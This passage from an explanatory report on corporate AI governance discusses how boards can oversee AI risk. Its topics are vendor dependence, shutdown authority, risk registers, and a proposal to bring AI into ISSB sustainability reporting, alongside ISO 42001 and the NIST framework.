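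At the manufacturer, a busy recruiter might paste résumés into a personal chatbot account and ask for the best ten. The company would then have a second screening tool that no fairness check covered. If management replied only that its policy forbids this, directors still wouldn't know what recruiters do. Management would have a stronger answer if it had given recruiters an approved tool they liked using, told them which data must never go into any other tool, and checked whether they complied.

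**Dependence on outside suppliers.** The developer questions help a board judge a vendor's product, but they don't cover what would happen if the vendor failed or raised its prices. Solway and Flynn imagine a bank that builds hundreds of processes on one vendor's platform over 12 to 18 months. When the price goes up and regulators demand more transparency, the bank finds that to leave, it would have to rebuild the processes, repeat the safety tests and retrain staff.

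The manufacturer's directors could ask how long it would take to replace the screener and what would happen to hiring in the meantime. They should also ask who holds the records. If the applicants' scores exist only in the vendor's system, the company could lose its evidence about the screener's fairness when the contract ends.

**Authority to stop a system.** Witzel and Bhargava include disposal in a model's life cycle, but never ask who can switch it off. The IoD says the board should keep a final veto over any AI system, including one already in use. It also wants a review committee with formal power to pause or veto projects. Both powers are useful for planned decisions, but a board that meets a few times a year can't respond quickly in an emergency. Someone in management needs the power to stop the screener the same day, without first having to persuade the head of HR.

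If management answers, "We would escalate it," a director can ask for the name of the person who would decide and the date the company last practised a shutdown. Practice matters because, without the screener, recruiters would have to read the applications themselves. If they no longer have the time or skill to do that, managers will be reluctant to stop the screener, even if the policy allows it.

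## Fitting AI into risk management and ESG reporting

Most large companies already use enterprise risk management, a company-wide process for identifying, ranking, treating and reporting risks of every kind. On Voices of Leadership, Witzel said many would set up processes specific to AI and data and "ingest" them into this existing framework. Directors already receive its reports, so they wouldn't need a separate channel for AI.

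### AI in the risk register

Risk managers keep a register, which lists each risk with an owner, a rating and a planned response. Here is how the manufacturer's résumé screener might appear in one (the entry is invented):

| Part of the entry | Résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Risk | Qualified applicants from one group lose out more often than others |
| Owner | Head of HR |
| Rating | Medium likelihood, high impact |
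| Response | Compare groups' interview rates every quarter, job by job |
| Trigger for an early review | A ratio below 0.80, or a software update from the vendor |
| Report to directors | Every quarter, and within a week of a bad result |

The trigger matters more for AI than for most risks because drift or a vendor's update can make the screener's rating wrong within weeks. A factory's flood risk, by contrast, changes slowly enough for an annual review.

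The company also has to decide whether to give AI its own entry or spread it across the entries for hiring, privacy and cybersecurity. Spreading it out gives each risk an owner who understands the consequences, but nobody may notice that several systems depend on one supplier.

Suppose three systems each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three run on one vendor's model and fail only when that model does, the chance is 1 in 20. The three ratings would be the same in both cases, so the risk register needs another entry for the shared supplier.

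Companies often send directors only the highest-rated risks. If the rating counts only harm to the company, the board might never hear about an AI screening tool that treats applicants unfairly. A simple remedy is to tell the board about every AI system that affects people's jobs, credit or health, whatever its rating.

### The cost to small companies

Witzel worries that AI will widen the "chasm" between small and large companies because governing it involves so much overhead. She gave no figures, but arithmetic supports her concern, since much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If testing and monitoring a screener costs $60,000 a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $600 million and 1% for one with sales of $6 million.

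Small companies do have some advantages. They usually run fewer systems, and the owner may know everyone who uses them. They can also share costs through a vendor that tests its product once for all its customers, although those tests won't show how the product treats one company's applicants. Lighter rules for small companies would be harder to justify when the system is risky, because an unfair rejection hurts an applicant just as much when the employer is small.

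### The argument for using ESG

Witzel and Bhargava want companies to report AI risk to investors as well as manage it internally. Their argument in the CIGI paper starts with the growing importance of intangible assets, such as software, reputation and employees' skills. They cite a study by the advisory firm Ocean Tomo in which intangibles' share of the S&P 500's market value rose from 17% in 1975 to 84% in 2015. Analysts usually get such figures by subtracting tangible assets from market value, so the 84% also includes investors' optimism. The increase is still large enough to support the premise that intangibles have become more important.

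They argue that AI is one of these assets, because it helps a company get more from its data and staff, and that it is also a source of risk. Ordinary accounts show neither well. An unfair model appears in the accounts only once it leads to a fine, a settlement or lost sales. ESG reporting is meant to catch such "pre-financial" risks earlier. It is already organized under the four headings, from governance to metrics and targets, that the paper uses to group its sample questions. Many companies also have staff who produce these reports. Witzel and Bhargava cite a 2021 survey in which more than 90% of S&P 500 companies had published one, though they concede that the quality of the data varied considerably.

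The last step is the weakest, because even if the accounts miss AI risk, a company can describe it elsewhere in its annual report. In Canada, it may have to do so. The Canadian Securities Administrators, in *CSA updates market on approach to climate-related and diversity-related disclosure projects*, point out that securities law already requires companies to disclose material climate risks in the same way as other material information. The same principle would cover a material AI risk. ESG reporting could add a common format that lets investors compare companies.

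The argument also depends on whose interests count. Under financial materiality, a company reports only what matters to investors. Under double materiality, it also reports its significant effects on people and the environment, even if they never cost it anything. Witzel and Bhargava use financial materiality because the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes global standards for sustainability reporting to investors, does. They don't deny the value of wider disclosure, but they think the ISSB's approach is the best place to start.

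### What Bard's mistake cost Google

Their main evidence that AI risk is financially material is a one-day fall in Google's share price in February 2023. They write that the shares fell 9%, wiping out US$100 billion of market value, after Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error. In a promotional example, Bard had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system.

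The 9% fall and the $100 billion loss are both roughly right, but they describe different points in the trading day. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were down about 9% at their lowest point on 8 February and closed 7.7% lower. Alphabet had been worth nearly $1.4 trillion, so the $100 billion matches the closing fall, while a 9% fall would have been a loss of about $125 billion.

The cause of the fall is less certain. The day before, Microsoft had announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. On the day itself, Google held an AI event in Paris that disappointed many viewers, and the Nasdaq index fell by about 1.7%. Investors may have been reacting more to the possibility that Google was losing its lead in search than to a mistake about a telescope. The shares were back above their earlier price by May, which suggests that the initial reaction was at least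 partly temporary.

The episode shows that news about AI can move the share price of a company whose future seems to depend on AI, but not that investors would respond to what Witzel and Bhargava want companies to publish, such as who oversees a model and how staff test it. It is also an odd example of risk, because the error harmed hardly anyone, while the manufacturer's screener could treat hundreds of people unfairly without affecting the share price.

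### The proposal to the ISSB

Witzel and Bhargava suggest that three kinds of information about AI may be material:

- the company's overall strategy, policies and procedures for AI
- the policies and procedures for each use case
- measurements of how well both are working

They looked for this information in the SASB standards, a set of disclosure standards for 77 industries that the ISSB now maintains. They chose the standard for software and IT services because it overlaps most with AI. Under its privacy and security headings, a company reports figures such as the number of data breaches, the number of users affected and losses from privacy lawsuits. There are no measures of a model's accuracy, fairness or explainability. A software company could therefore truthfully report no breaches while its product turned down loan applicants unfairly.

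The paper makes eight recommendations, aimed mainly at the ISSB's working groups:

1. Include AI in the global standards for sustainability reporting.
2. Consider both general requirements and requirements for particular industries or topics.
3. Agree on a definition of AI after consulting stakeholders.
4. Have each company publish a statement of context about its role in AI.
5. Let that statement influence what else the company must disclose.
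6. Use tiers or thresholds to spare companies with only low-risk AI.
7. Adapt the ISSB's general questions to AI.
8. Check whether the SASB standards cover AI risks that differ by industry, or between developers and users.

In the statement of context, a company would say whether it develops AI, buys it or hosts it on a platform, and whether it does so for its own use or for others. This gives six possible roles, and a company can have several. A bank might build its own fraud model and buy a chatbot, for example. Readers need this information because the same disclosure can mean different things depending on the company's role. Not knowing what data a model was trained on is common for a buyer but alarming for the developer.

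The tiers would determine how much a company reports. A company that uses little AI could mention it among its other sustainability disclosures. One that develops or uses AI intensively, or has even one high-risk application, "should be encouraged" to report on AI separately. Although the manufacturer uses little AI overall, its screener would probably put it in the upper tier.

Witzel and Bhargava don't say where the threshold should be or who would check a company's choice of tier. A careless company could overlook its riskiest system and so report less than a careful competitor. A standard could reduce this problem by naming uses that always count as high-risk, such as hiring and lending. The European Union's AI Act, which the paper describes, already sorts systems into risk categories set by law.

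### What the ISSB has done about AI

The ISSB has not written an AI standard. It issued its first two standards in June 2023, two months before CIGI published the paper, which still worked from a draft. One covers climate, and the other covers sustainability risks in general. The general standard has no AI-specific requirements, but a company that applies it may have to disclose an AI risk that could affect its prospects.

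AI influenced the ISSB's plans for the SASB standards in 2026. *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), a staff paper for the ISSB's July meeting, compared three options. The first was to revise the six standards for technology and communications companies. The second was to address one or more subjects, possibly including AI, across all 77 standards. The third was to review how the standards classify industries and which topics they cover.

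Staff recommended the technology sector, partly because investors wanted better information about it and partly because AI was changing its products and operations. Staff also thought it would be hard to gather good evidence from dozens of industries at once, and risky to add a topic to an industry's standard without reviewing how that standard defined the industry. All 12 board members agreed on 22 July, according to the ISSB's meeting summary (2026), and staff began preparing a draft.

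This partly meets Witzel and Bhargava's eighth recommendation, since the six include the software standard they criticised. But the manufacturer and the lender are outside the technology sector, so the revision won't address résumé screening or credit scoring in their industries. Witzel and Bhargava had argued that most industries would soon face material AI risks, so AI topics should run across the standards. The staff's practical objections are reasonable, but they mean that the standards for AI's developers will be revised before those for most of its users. Staff did say that the work could inform later updates for other industries. The ISSB plans to consult on its next priorities in 2027, for a programme starting in 2028.

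Even the technology revision may take a while. The ISSB proposed full revisions for nine other industries in July 2025, and staff were still reviewing the comments a year later, according to its *Enhancing the SASB Standards*. Companies can also decide that a SASB measure doesn't apply to them, because they must only "refer to and consider the applicability of" the standards, as ESG Today's *ISSB Kicks Off Update of Sector-Focused SASB Sustainability Reporting Standards* explains. Forvis Mazars' *ISSB's project on enhancing the SASB standards* reports that some companies and investors find this status confusing, and the ISSB discussed clarifying it in October 2026.

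A bigger obstacle is that most of the largest technology companies are in the United States, which does not require companies to use ISSB standards. By the ISSB staff's count, 20 companies make up 74% of the technology sector's value in a major global share index, and 16 of them are in the United States. Many of the companies with the most to disclose about AI could therefore ignore the revised standards unless their investors or another country insisted.

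### Canada's pause and the retreat from ESG

The Canadian Sustainability Standards Board issued standards based on the ISSB's in December 2024, but companies don't have to use them. On 23 April 2025, securities regulators paused work on a mandatory climate disclosure rule to help companies adapt to developments in the US and elsewhere, according to Forvis Mazars' *Jurisdictional adoption update for Canada*. Ellmen (2026) reports in *Canada is aligning with Europe. Will that include compulsory climate reporting?* that Canada was still waiting for compulsory rules in November 2026 while its largest trading partners moved ahead with theirs. A report described by Beer (2026) in *Climate Disclosure Pause Costs Canada $44B in Sustainable Foreign Investment* estimates the cost of the delay, but any such figure depends on a guess about what investors would otherwise have done.

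TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) reports that nearly 50 countries have taken steps towards adopting ISSB standards since June 2023. But over the same period, the US rolled back its sustainability reporting rules and the EU set out to simplify its own. Brazil, an early adopter, gave up mandatory reporting in June 2026 and now lets companies explain why they haven't complied. Many of the adopting countries have started with climate, so their rules may not cover AI for years.

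Witzel responds to critics who call ESG "woke" by describing it as "a very business oriented concept". This fairly describes the version she and Bhargava propose, which covers only what matters to investors. They also suggest another name for it, "integrated financial and non-financial governance". SustainableBiz Canada's *Corporate laws guard Canada from U.S. anti-ESG wave* reports research suggesting that Canada's legal system has protected its investors from some of the most aggressive tactics of the backlash against ESG.

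But a better name wouldn't compel companies to report. Governments and regulators have retreated mostly from requiring reports, and still encourage them. Voluntary reporting is a poor way to learn about AI risk because companies with unfair or badly monitored systems have the most reason not to report.

The Canadian Securities Administrators note in *Canadian securities regulators publish report on continuous disclosure reviews* (2026), released on 3 December, that more companies are mentioning AI in their disclosures and that some make false, misleading or exaggerated claims about how they use it. An AI section in an ESG report could include such claims too, so Witzel and Bhargava's questions about metrics would be more useful there than another description of the company's policies.

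### Harm that investors may not feel

A rejected applicant might never learn that software made the decision, and so might never complain or sue. The employer could then treat people unfairly for years at little cost to itself, and so might have nothing to report under financial materiality.

Defenders of investor-focused reporting can reply that harm to others often ends up as a cost to the company. TriplePundit makes this point about climate change, which investors once treated as somebody else's problem. This argument is strongest for harms that attract publicity, lawsuits or new laws, and it doesn't help people who are hurt before then.

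Witzel and Bhargava acknowledge another gap: one company's conduct can hurt the returns of others. If a company spends less on security and its AI agent damages its customers' systems, its report might show only the savings, even though a pension fund that owns shares in it and hundreds of other companies could lose money.

Some governments want wider reporting. China's version of the ISSB standards encourages companies to consider their effects on people and the planet. In April 2026, EU regulators suggested bringing their own broader rules closer to the ISSB's, but French business and banking groups, among others, feared this would create a two-tier system that gave more weight to financial topics. The regulators dropped the idea within weeks.

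Other proposals for AI focus more on these effects. According to Witzel and Bhargava, James Brusseau found existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI and proposed a new model based on widely shared ethical principles. Henrik Skaug Sætra first assessed AI against the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which include reducing poverty and inequality. He then developed an "AI ESG protocol" for assessing a company's AI capabilities, assets and activities and tracing where in the supply chain their effects occur. Brusseau's approach would probably reveal the unfair screener soonest because fairness is a standard principle of AI ethics. Sætra's is better suited to effects outside the company, such as the energy a supplier uses to train a model. The ISSB's main advantage over both is that governments are already writing its standards into law.

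In 2024, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and the fund manager Alphinity released a more practical alternative, an ESG-AI framework based on discussions with 28 companies. It helps investors work out which uses of AI have important environmental or social effects, then judge how well a company governs them. Investors can use it now, without waiting for a standard-setter. But they still depend on what companies choose to tell them, and the 28 companies that agreed to discuss the subject may be more open than most.

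### ISO 42001 and the NIST framework

A board that mainly wants its company to manage AI well has more direct tools than an ESG report, such as the free, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers the whole organisation, while a company can apply the others to each system. The manufacturer would map which applicants the screener affects, measure how each group fares, and manage any gap by changing the system or switching it off.

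ISO 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its AI. Its requirements cover leadership, planning, staff competence, daily operation, internal audits and continual improvement. Witzel and Bhargava described the standard before its final version came out in December 2023. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it, which gives directors some evidence that doesn't come from management. But the certificate covers only the management system, so a certified company could still have an unfair screening tool.

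Both guide work inside a company better than ESG reporting does, because they cover what staff should do before anyone writes a report. But neither requires a company to publish its results, so investors and applicants may learn nothing from them. Witzel and Bhargava treat the two approaches as complementary, and suggest borrowing from ISO 42001 for the statement of context.

It makes sense for a large company to manage AI with one of these frameworks and report on it to investors under the ISSB's four headings. A small company with one risky system could start by applying the NIST framework to that system alone, and pay for certification only if customers ask for it.
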